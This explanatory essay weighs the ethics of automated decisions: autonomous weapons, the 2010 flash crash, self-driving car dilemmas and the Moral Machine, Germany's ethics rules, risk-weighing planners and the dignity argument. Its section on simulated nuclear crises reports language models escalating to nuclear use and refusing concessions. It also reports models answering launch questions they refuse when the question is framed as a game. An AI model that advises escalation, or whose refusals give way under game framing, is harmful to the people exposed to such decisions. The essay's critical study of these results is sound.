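Automated weapons can also do harm when others copy them. The army that first develops targeting software pays for the research and the failed tests, while an armed group that gets hold of it may need only a drone and a small computer. The computers recovered from Russian drones had unencrypted memories, so anyone who finds an unexploded one may be able to study its software and perhaps reuse it. A government deciding whether to use such a drone has good reason to consider that its own troops may later face a copy, but much less reason to consider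 copies being used in another country's civil war.

Rivals also push each other to automate. If only one side removes the human check, its drones can keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio links. If the other side follows, neither has an advantage, but both have weapons that attack without review, and neither wants to restore the human check alone. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within the next few years. McAuliffe worries that the incentives to use them will completely push aside human decisions about proportionate force and protecting civilians.

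This has the same structure as the car buyers' dilemma, except that a government can force all car buyers to accept the same rule, while no authority can reliably force Russia and Ukraine to do so.

A state may gain by making its own weapons harder to control. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control, since a leader who can still back down may seem to be bluffing. The state making the threat gains bargaining power, but everyone in range shares the risk that the machine will carry out the threat by mistake.

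### The flash crash of 2010

Automated decisions can combine to do great damage even if each program does what its owner intended. In the best-documented case, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a stock index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It recovered nearly all of this in the next fifteen minutes, and no economic news explained either movement, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

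CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the official explanation of the crash. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a large investor's program began selling 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value depends on a share index. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales. The investor's program responded to the rising trading volume by selling faster.

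The high volume overstated the number of real buyers, because the high-frequency programs were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. The official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), called this a "hot-potato" effect. By 2:45, longer-term investors and institutions had sold over 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. The price of an E-Mini had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes.

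At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to rise almost immediately afterwards. This timing does not establish that a short pause is enough to stop a runaway interaction between machines. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent after the pause, between 2:46 and 2:49, before returning to $39.51. Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of some trades were arriving late, and that the recovery started soon after the data feed began labelling them as delayed. They think this correction may have helped traders to return, perhaps in combination with the pause.

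The cause of the crash is also disputed. The US government accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and think the big automated sale was enough to explain it in such an unsettled market. Nobody can rerun the afternoon to check, and outside analysts don't have the programs that were trading.

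Automated weapons could create a similar feedback loop. For example, one navy's automatic gun might shoot down a drone that came too close. The other navy's software might classify the shot as the start of an attack and launch a missile, and the first navy's software might then fire back. Both systems could be following their rules, and the commanders might learn of the fighting only after it ended. No one would have the power to pause both sides, as the operator of a financial exchange can pause trading.

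The comparison between automated trading and automated weapons has limits. A trading program can place thousands of orders without moving anything, whereas weapons have to fly to their targets and eventually run out. Leaders would often have minutes rather than milliseconds to intervene, though that may still be too little time if they can't reach the other side or don't yet know what happened. The deaths of a sunken ship's crew are also permanent, unlike a fall in prices, which can be reversed.

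### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Software that advises leaders could also speed up a crisis. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

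At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore be reckless in another. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

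These results don't show how likely a model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The countries were imaginary, the games had winners, and no human players took part for comparison. Playing a game may itself make a model less restrained. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to say whether to launch when asked directly, but will decide when the launch is a move in an academic game.

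A larger test gave a much less alarming result. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action for real countries in 76 crisis scenarios. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and making threats in 8% to 22%.

The two studies' results differ partly because one counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include one. This is still far below 95%, so the competition, the scenarios or the models must also have mattered.

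Jensen and colleagues raise a different concern, that the models' answers were unstable. They asked each model each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a leader in a hurry may still read a model's advice. It would be worrying if that advice could change when an aide sent the same request again.

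### Does automation make war easier to start?

Soldiers' deaths are one of the main losses a government faces when it goes to war. If machines take the soldiers' place, more governments may decide that a war is worth fighting, and the people they attack will suffer much of the harm. Dombrovszki answers this objection with an argument that the philosopher Bradley Strawser first made in defence of remotely flown drones. The argument is that any military advantage can tempt a government into an unjust war, as gunpowder, steel and steam did, so anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for this reason should also reject nearly every other new weapon.

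We can test this reply with a small model in which a leader goes to war if p × V is greater than C. Here p is the chance of winning, V is the value of victory to the leader, set at 100, and C is what the leader loses by going to war.

| Situation | p | C | p × V | War? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new weapon | 0.60 | 70 | 60 | No |
| Attacker alone gets better rifles | 0.75 | 70 | 75 | Yes |
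| Both sides get better rifles | 0.60 | 70 | 60 | No |
| Attacker alone replaces soldiers with machines | 0.60 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Both sides replace soldiers with machines | 0.60 | 40 | 60 | Yes |

Strawser is right that an ordinary military advantage can also make the difference in a decision to attack. But better rifles no longer give the attacker an advantage once the defender has them too, while machines that replace soldiers may keep saving soldiers' lives even when both sides have them. So it is consistent to worry more about these machines than about most other new weapons.

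The result depends on the numbers. The defender's machines might lower p by making an invasion harder, or raise C by striking the attacker's cities. If p fell to 0.35, the leader would not invade even at the lower cost. A gun that can only shoot down incoming missiles is more likely to discourage a war than to cause one.

The threshold objection is mainly an objection to fighting without soldiers present, whether or not a person approves each strike. A remotely flown drone already keeps its pilot out of danger. A drone that picks its own targets needs fewer operators and can withstand some jamming, but most of the reduction in risk to soldiers comes from removing the pilot from the aircraft.

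Real wars provide little evidence about whether AI-guided drones make governments more willing to go to war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, before either side had many of these drones, so they can't explain the decision to invade. Comparing countries that have such weapons with countries that don't would be misleading, because governments that expect to fight are more likely to buy them.

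### Making the decision-maker pay

On the roads, lawsuits and insurance can make companies count the harm they do to others. If an injured pedestrian can sue, the company has a reason to prevent the injury. Insurance turns the risk into a regular premium, which should be higher for a more dangerous fleet. But insurers find it difficult to cover a fault shared by many cars, because claims from 10,000 cars could arrive on the same day after decades without any.

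Lawsuits are less useful for traffic jams, since few people would sue over a ten-minute delay. A tax or charge would work better. If a stalled taxi costs other road users $10 a minute, charging the company $10 a minute would give it the right incentive to hire more remote staff. The charge would have to be much higher for a taxi stalled in front of a fire station.

Safety rules are the best tool for rare disasters because they apply before anyone gets hurt. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the San Francisco failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. The publication also cites a paper from two months earlier that urged officials to check whether companies were ready before an emergency. After the Wuhan failure, the Chinese government suspended new permits for self-driving cars nationwide. The suspension protects people from the next shared fault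 but delays any benefit from safer driving.

These remedies have gaps even in peacetime. When Gioino wrote in May 2026, the United States had no federal law on the safety of self-driving cars. In California, state agencies regulate the cars, so San Francisco's mayor has little power over the taxis that block the city's streets. At the March hearing, Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it had for each car, the number they would most need to judge the risk of another backlog.

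In war, the same remedies mostly fail. A family in Zaporizhzhia has no realistic way to make the Russian army pay, ordinary insurance policies usually exclude war, and no regulator can inspect an enemy's drones before they take off. An army could take compensation for each civilian it kills out of the budget of the unit responsible. This would work like a tax, but only if the army investigated its own strikes honestly and set the compensation for foreign lives high enough to change what its officers did.

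Between rival states, fear of retaliation can partly substitute for a court. Each side may hold back a weapon as long as the other does. This requires each to know what the other is doing, and autonomy is hard to see from outside. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove the need for human approval without changing a drone's appearance. States could instead agree on visible limits, such as keeping armed drones a certain distance from a border or allowing automatic fire only against incoming munitions.

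Rival militaries could also agree on a pause like those used by stock exchanges. Each side's weapons could stop after a set number of automatic shots and stay off until a person restarted them, while the two commands kept a direct line open. Neither side would lose much by pausing in a crisis that neither wanted. But a side that had chosen war would have a strong reason to keep firing while the other's weapons were paused.

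Controls on suppliers wouldn't require trusting an enemy, but they work best for rare and expensive parts. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones is cheap and easy to buy, so restricting it would burden many harmless users and probably wouldn't keep it from a determined army.

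## What should a machine do when every option harms someone?

A driver whose brakes fail has about a second to choose between hitting the people on the crossing and hitting the wall beside it, and most of us would call the result a reflex. A self-driving car would follow a policy that its engineers wrote beforehand for every car in the fleet.

Courts can excuse a driver's split-second reaction. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) explained that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others breaks the law but is not necessarily to blame. Engineers can't claim they panicked, because they decide in advance how a car will respond. They also can't avoid the decision by writing no rule for such cases, because a car that simply brakes will hit whoever is in its lane. The Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street because its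 designers had decided beforehand what it should do after a minor collision.

### The trolley problem

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can stay on the main track and kill five people or turn onto a side track and kill one. About 90% of people say they would turn. Foot compared the driver with a judge who could prevent deadly riots by having an innocent person executed. The execution seems plainly wrong, even if it would also result in one death instead of five. Foot explained the difference by arguing that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The driver will kill somebody either way and should kill as few as possible, whereas the judge would be killing one person to help others.

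Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. On Foot's account, the bystander should leave the switch alone because he kills nobody by doing nothing, but Thomson thought he was allowed to turn the trolley. She also thought it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, and only about 10% of people approve of pushing him. The "trolley problem" proper is to explain why turning the trolley is acceptable and pushing the man isn't. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that no explanation has convinced many philosophers, and that Thomson eventually withdrew the claim that the bystander may turn the trolley.

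In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) think that swerving a car is comparable to turning a trolley, and they have invented a footbridge case for cars. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a tiny self-driving car, with one passenger inside, into its path. They accept swerving but reject using the passenger as a barrier, whereas software programmed only to minimise deaths would do both.

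### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, put cases of this kind to the public through an online game. Players saw a car that was about to crash and clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually 13 times in a session. The scenarios varied nine factors:

- people or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
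- crossing legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- swerving or staying on course

The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each scenario mixed several factors, so the researchers estimated how much each one changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the others. Being young rather than old raised that chance by 49 percentage points. Players also had very strong preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, and weaker but clear preferences for saving women, fit people and those of high status.

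The 130 countries with at least 100 players fell into three groups. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some places France once ruled. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. Players from individualistic cultures cared more about the number of lives, and those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

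The players were volunteers who had found a website, so they don't represent their countries. A bigger problem is that they couldn't choose to treat two people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simpler version with British and American samples. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. In a different group that could also choose to treat them equally, 97.9% did. Adding that option also reduced the share who favoured people of high status from 79.7% to 12.7%.

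Awad and colleagues objected, in a reply to Bigman and Gray, that the wording made equality attractive, since the other options mentioned killing and "treat equally" did not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this with a second study, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, too, gender mattered to very few people.

The reply also contains unpublished data from 585,531 players, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Players now wanted to ignore social status, but most still favoured the young. But each slider started near the position that the player's earlier answers implied, which may have discouraged players from moving it to the middle. The evidence is therefore fairly clear on status, but on age it depends on how researchers ask.

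Even the preference for saving more lives is disputed. Hölzer reads a supplementary table from Bigman and Gray's second study as showing that 81.6% preferred equal treatment to saving the larger group. But Awad and colleagues wrote in their reply that this was the one question where equal treatment was not the most common answer, and the slider data also show strong support for saving more people. The preference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

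### Are these the right cases?

The outcomes in a trolley case are certain, but a car's software can only estimate whether the shape ahead is a person, where it will move, and how badly a collision would injure it. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, and sometimes cannot count the people in a group. Applying a rule to spare children would therefore often mean guessing who is a child. Even without such a rule, children may be at a disadvantage because small bodies are harder for sensors to detect.

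Such crashes are also rare. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* describes two critics, Johannes Himmelreich and Heather Roff, who would rather study everyday situations such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. Awad and colleagues answer that people need to agree on a rule however rare the cases are. They add that nobody knows how often the cases occur, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. Rarity seems a good reason to spend less effort on these cases, but not to leave the behaviour of a whole fleet to chance.

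Hölzer recommends that cars brake by default instead of swerving. A major practical advantage is that the software doesn't need to identify or count the people at risk. Braking will sometimes kill five people when a swerve would have killed one, but a swerve based on a wrong count could do the reverse.

The last objection is that a popular rule can still be unjust. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal racial bias, but no one would take that as a reason to build racist cars. Awad and colleagues accept that public opinion should not settle the matter, but they think policymakers need to know it because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* also defends considering public preferences, while acknowledging the experiment's limits.

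### Germany's rules

The German government's commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge, included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. It sought first to prevent dilemmas, and its Rule 5 requires manufacturers to use every practical means, from better brakes to limits on where a car may drive, to avoid critical situations.

When harm is unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. The commission admitted that this could go wrong, since "property" might be an oil tanker or a city's power supply, but it preferred a simple rule that engineers could implement. Rule 8 holds that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the situation to standardise.

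Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. This conflicts with Moral Machine players' preference for saving the young, and Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. Rule 9 also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

The commission tried to reconcile those last two provisions by looking at when people make the choice. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk is in the interest of everyone, including the people it later kills. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. Suppose a crash will kill either a group of five or one person alone, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of dying is one in six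 if the car always spares the group, compared with five in six if it always spares the lone person.

But the commission also required the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally, which is hard to do. Someone who always cycles alone would never be in the group of five, so whenever the rule applied to them, they would be the one harmed.

The commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several once the victims were identifiable. It followed a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court on a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The members could not agree on what a car should do if several people were already in immediate danger and it could only limit the number of deaths, a situation close to Foot's original case.

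The commission thought that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, but also that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. These principles can conflict, as in the commission's own example of a car on a mountain road that comes upon children playing and can either drive off the cliff with its occupant or head towards the children.

### A rights-based answer

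*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* looks for a solution in Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of ethics. The state may enforce duties of right, such as the duty not to kill, because they protect everyone's equal freedom. Nobody can enforce ethical duties, since acting ethically means acting for the right reason, and force can only change what people do. In the trolley problem, the man on the footbridge might even have an ethical duty to jump to save the five people on the track, but no one may push him. His right not to be killed takes priority over the bystander's ethical duty to help the five.

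The trolley driver's situation is different because both duties are duties of right. The driver must not kill the one and must not kill the five, and cannot obey both. Foot would decide by the number of victims, but the paper objects that the one person's complaint of being wronged is the same however many others are at risk. A legal system that demands the impossible is itself at fault, so legislators or courts have to revise the law until it is consistent. They may legitimately resolve the conflict either way if they follow a proper process.

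In the paper's example, five people illegally cross a motorway in front of a self-driving car, which can avoid them only by hitting a motorcyclist in the next lane. A manufacturer that must pay for every death will program the car to kill the motorcyclist, since one death costs less than five. But if pedestrians who are at fault get no compensation, the manufacturer will program the car to kill the five.

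This argument explains well who has the authority to decide, but is less satisfying about what they should decide. The motorway example exposes a weakness, because legislators may have written a compensation rule decades ago without imagining that it would determine whom a car hits. The argument requires a public decision, and a company minimising its legal bill is a poor substitute for one.

### Sharing small risks

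Most ethical choices in driving are far less dramatic. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room and move closer to oncoming traffic, or keep away from the traffic and pass closer to the cyclist. Nobody will probably get hurt either way, but the car's position changes who bears the risk. Suppose the software has two possible paths with these chances of death:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
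| Cyclist | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Passenger | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Largest individual risk | 0.004 | 0.003 |

A car that minimises total risk would take path A, while one that minimises the largest individual risk would take path B. If cars faced this choice 1,000 times, path A would kill about four cyclists and one passenger, and path B about three of each. Choosing B therefore saves one cyclist but kills two more passengers. Real overtaking is far safer, but dividing all the numbers by 10,000 would not change which path each car takes.

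The case for A is that fewer people die. The case for B is that the cyclist gets nothing from the car's journey and shouldn't carry four times the passenger's risk. The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which may be safer for both cyclist and passenger and only delay the journey.

### Software that weighs the principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned such principles into working code. Their software repeats four steps as the car drives:

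1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost, which normally combines risk, travel time and comfort. If no valid path exists, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path for a moment, then starts again.

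Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle or is a pedestrian or cyclist. It excludes age and gender by design.

The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum of several principles. One term is the average risk to all road users, and another is the average difference between their risks. A third, the "maximin" term, is based on the worst harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, so it differs from the largest individual risk in the table. A fourth gives less weight to risks faced by people who caused the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never zero weight.

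In the cyclist's case, the average risk is 0.0025 on path A and 0.003 on path B, which favours A. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.003 on A and zero on B, which favours B. The maximin term is tied if the worst collision would be equally deadly on both paths. If the weights are equal and responsibility is ignored, the first two terms add up to 0.0055 for A and 0.003 for B, so the car takes B. It would take A only if equality had less than a sixth of the weight of average risk.

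Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, to a "selfish" version that considered only the car's own risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical version, while those to the car were similar. In the simulated accidents, however, harm outside the car was similar under both versions, perhaps because there were so few accidents. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users did not react to the car.

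Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the criticism is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can oppose each other. Paths A and B show such a conflict. A weighted sum still produces an answer, but somebody has to choose the weights, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to society.

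Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that earlier planners calculate risk only from the car's own information. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have an exact planned path, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their software therefore also estimates how well other people can predict the car's movements. In one simulated merge, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its path, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't.

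Across 683 scenarios, counting everyone's perspective equally raised the car's own risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a selfish planner, and lowered the average score for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A fully altruistic planner, which left out the car's own perspective, did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The results for equal weighting are encouraging given the modest added risk to the car, but the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since good models of it don't yet exist, and the simulated traffic again did not react to the car.

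Researchers have also applied these principles to software that learns by trial and error. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds average risk, equality and maximin into the costs that a car learns to reduce. Without costs like these, manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour the passenger, because buyers prefer cars that protect them.

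### Why proportionality is not a sum

The cyclist and the passenger face the same kind of loss, so software can add or compare their risks. Proportionality in war requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which are different kinds of things. A computer might estimate that a strike has an 80% chance of destroying a radar and will kill three civilians on average, but it can't calculate from those estimates whether three deaths are excessive.

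Dombrovszki calls evaluating a proportionate attack a computational task at which machines are better than people. This is plausible for estimates, such as how far fragments will fly or how many people are likely to be in a building at noon, but much less plausible for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Destroying a radar may be vital on the night before a rescue mission and almost worthless a week later, when the aircraft it threatened have left. Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 argument for a ban on fully autonomous weapons Dombrovszki is answering, stresses that such judgements depend on context and are partly subjective.

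Programmers could avoid having a weapon weigh civilian deaths against a target's military value by setting a fixed limit, such as no more than five expected civilian deaths per strike. That would make the army's choice explicit, and lawyers could examine it before anyone fired. But the same limit would apply to a command bunker and a parked lorry, and five deaths might be excessive for the lorry. Separate limits for each type of target would be better, though they still wouldn't account for day-to-day changes in a target's value.

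An average also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. A strike that is certain to kill five people and one with a 5% chance of killing 100 both have an expected toll of five. If a weapon makes 40 strikes, each with an expected toll of four, every strike passes the test, but the expected total is 160. The limit would be safest if the weapon could never fire above it and a person still judged the cases below it. If the limit were used as permission to fire, it would replace the legal question with a different and easier one.

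### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

Distinction means telling lawful targets from the people and objects that the law protects. Better sensors could partly solve this problem for tanks. Human Rights Watch is more concerned about people, such as fighters without uniforms, soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and civilians, who lose their protection while they take part in the fighting.

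Software might recognise surrender by looking for raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped rifle. It would need to detect these signs from a distance, perhaps through smoke, and work out whether the person meant to surrender. A soldier with one injured arm can't raise both hands. A crew inside an armoured vehicle may have no gesture that a drone overhead can detect. If the software accepted any white cloth as surrender, enemies would soon learn to carry one for protection.

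Injury is no easier for software to judge, because a soldier who appears motionless on a thermal camera could be unconscious, hiding or aiming. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target, so the software would have to judge whether the person was still able and willing to fight.

The evidence needed to judge whether a civilian is a lawful target may stretch over hours. A man with a phone on a roof could be directing artillery or looking for a signal to call his family. If he is directing artillery, he is a lawful target, but he may not be one the next day if he has gone back to his shop. Software that kept him on a target list would then misapply the law, even if it had identified him correctly at first.

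Even highly accurate targeting software can endanger civilians. Suppose it correctly classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. In a village with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would mark about ten people from each group as fighters, so half of those marked would be civilians. In a trench with 990 fighters and 10 civilians, only about one in 10,000 people marked would be a civilian. An accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging a weapon's safety unless one also knows where the army will use it.

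### Narrow tasks, empty areas and holding fire

This calculation also supports the optimists. Dombrovszki argues that engineers can limit weapons by place and time, combine several sensors, analyse behaviour, and give friendly forces transponders that identify them. He doubts that telling soldiers from civilians is harder than driving in a city, where a car has to interpret a police officer's hand signals and deal with drivers who break the rules. This was speculation in 2021, as he admits, but the part about driving has held up, since driverless taxis now cope with busy streets.

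The success of self-driving taxis is weaker evidence for autonomous weapons than it seems, because pedestrians rarely try to deceive a taxi's sensors. Dombrovszki grants that camouflage and deception are normal in war, but he thinks everyone wants a clear distinction between civilians and combatants. Guerrillas often don't, because looking like civilians keeps them alive.

Restricting weapons to narrow tasks helps most when the target is an object. An anti-missile gun, for example, doesn't have to recognise surrender. Restricting weapons to empty areas protects civilians but not wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are found where the fighting is. Areas also don't stay empty, and an army may not want them empty, as the attack on the filling station in Zaporizhzhia showed.

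Holding fire when unsure is perhaps the best of these ideas. A frightened soldier may shoot first to stay alive, but a drone has no crew to protect, so it can let a doubtful target go. Programmers still have to decide how much doubt is too much. If a weapon may fire when a target is 95% likely to be legitimate, one in 20 of the targets right at that threshold will be a mistake, even if the probabilities are accurate. And a warship that holds fire against a possible missile puts its own crew at risk, so commanders will be tempted to lower the threshold where speed matters most.

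### Keep a human, or decide openly in advance?

The commission's rule 8 gives a reason to keep people involved in these decisions. A general rule can't anticipate every feature of a real emergency, and the commission doubted that software could replace a responsible driver's moral judgement. It also worried that when a programmer decides whether you drive off a cliff, even a correct decision is no longer yours. The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the business ethicist and commission member Christoph Lütge, opens with a heading that says programmers should not decide who lives and who dies.

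For cars, this argument requires too much of the driver. As Geisslinger and colleagues note, drivers in an emergency mostly act on instinct, so they rarely make the careful moral judgement that software would replace. A person also can't sit idle for months and then take over in the last second. Leaving the dilemmas to a human would therefore mean having a human drive all the time and giving up whatever lives automation saves. The commission itself accepted driverless cars as long as they reduced harm overall.

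Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues divide the question better, by separating the moral choice each person faces about risking their life for a stranger from the political choice a community must make together about the software in everyone's cars. Paulo and Kirchmair want policymakers to combine moral theory with public preferences, excluding those that come from bias or bad survey design. Hölzer replies that they don't explain how to balance the two when they conflict. Still, a published rule that voters can criticise seems clearly better than one hidden in a company's code. Governments have begun to write such rules. According to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Germany led the world with a law in 2021, and the European Union followed in August 2022.

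There is more reason to keep a person involved in decisions about weapons than in those made by self-driving cars, even leaving aside whether a machine can act for the right reasons. A commander attacking a fuel depot often has minutes or hours to decide, can ask for more information, and may know that the depot matters less today than it did yesterday. This argument is weak when there are only seconds to stop a missile.

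Deciding openly is also harder in war. The civilians at risk often live in another country and have no vote on the rule. And if an army announced that its weapons could attack a radar when the strike would kill no more than five civilians, an unscrupulous enemy could protect its radars by keeping six civilians beside each one. The army therefore has good reason to keep such numbers secret, though it could safely publish simpler limits, such as a promise that its autonomous weapons will never target people.

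## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If he is right, many common objections to these weapons will lose their force, because they are about mistakes the weapons might make. But some philosophers think it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill even if it only ever picked lawful targets.

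### The case for autonomous weapons

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) sets out Arkin's reasons before criticising them. Robots don't feel the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. They can take more risks to confirm a target, for example by going close enough to see whether a man is carrying a rifle or a folded umbrella. They may also have better sensors, combine information faster and avoid some human biases.

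Arkin asks only that robots do better than the average soldier. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, he relies mainly on a 2006 study of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Soldiers admitted to many war crimes, said they had seen others go unreported, and often did not know what counts as a war crime. The study is good evidence that the human standard is low, but it can't show that any machine has reached it.

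In 2010, Bradley Strawser defended remotely flown drones with a "principle of unnecessary risk". He argued, roughly, that anyone who orders a person to do something good should not expose that person to a deadly risk if a safer method would work as well. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) builds on this principle. Guns, tanks and planes all moved soldiers further from danger, and autonomous weapons could move them further still.

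Strawser's principle is plausible, but it is a weaker argument for autonomous weapons than it seems. It applies only in a just war, since an army with no right to fight has no good goal to pursue. Remote control without autonomy already provides most of the protection. The principle also excludes methods that are unjust or make the world worse, so it doesn't support letting a machine decide to kill if that is wrong in itself.

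### Would fewer mistakes be enough?

Sparrow doubts that autonomous weapons will soon be reliable enough for fighting in cities, but he accepts that they might outperform people against ships, tanks or aircraft in a limited area. Even so, he denies that doing better than the average soldier would be enough to justify using them. Suppose soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten enemy fighters. A soldier who negligently killed two could not defend himself by pointing out that others kill three, because we expect soldiers to kill no civilians through negligence.

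This is true of the soldier, who could have taken more care, but a commander who has to attack may be choosing between soldiers who will probably kill three civilians and machines that will probably kill two. Sending the soldiers would then probably kill one more civilian. Sparrow says that only someone who cares about nothing except the number of civilian deaths could defend sending the machines. That seems too strong, because a person can care about other things and still think that one more dead civilian needs a very good justification.

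The people at risk may also prefer the machines. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams, who argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army did much more damage. People flew those drones, so the example is about precision rather than autonomy. Sparrow objects that such a preference isn't real consent. The civilians may have done nothing to bring the war on themselves, and the attacker is in effect telling them to accept the machines or face badly trained teenagers with guns.

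He is right that this preference doesn't give anyone permission to attack, but it may still be a good reason to choose one method over another once an attack is going to happen. Someone hiding in a cellar probably cares more about surviving than about who or what chooses the targets.

### Human dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. His argument from dignity goes roughly like this:

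1. People have a dignity that forbids anyone to kill them as if they were objects.
2. A machine can only treat a person as an object, because it has no understanding that a life is at stake.
3. So it violates people's dignity to let a machine decide to kill them, even if they are lawful targets.

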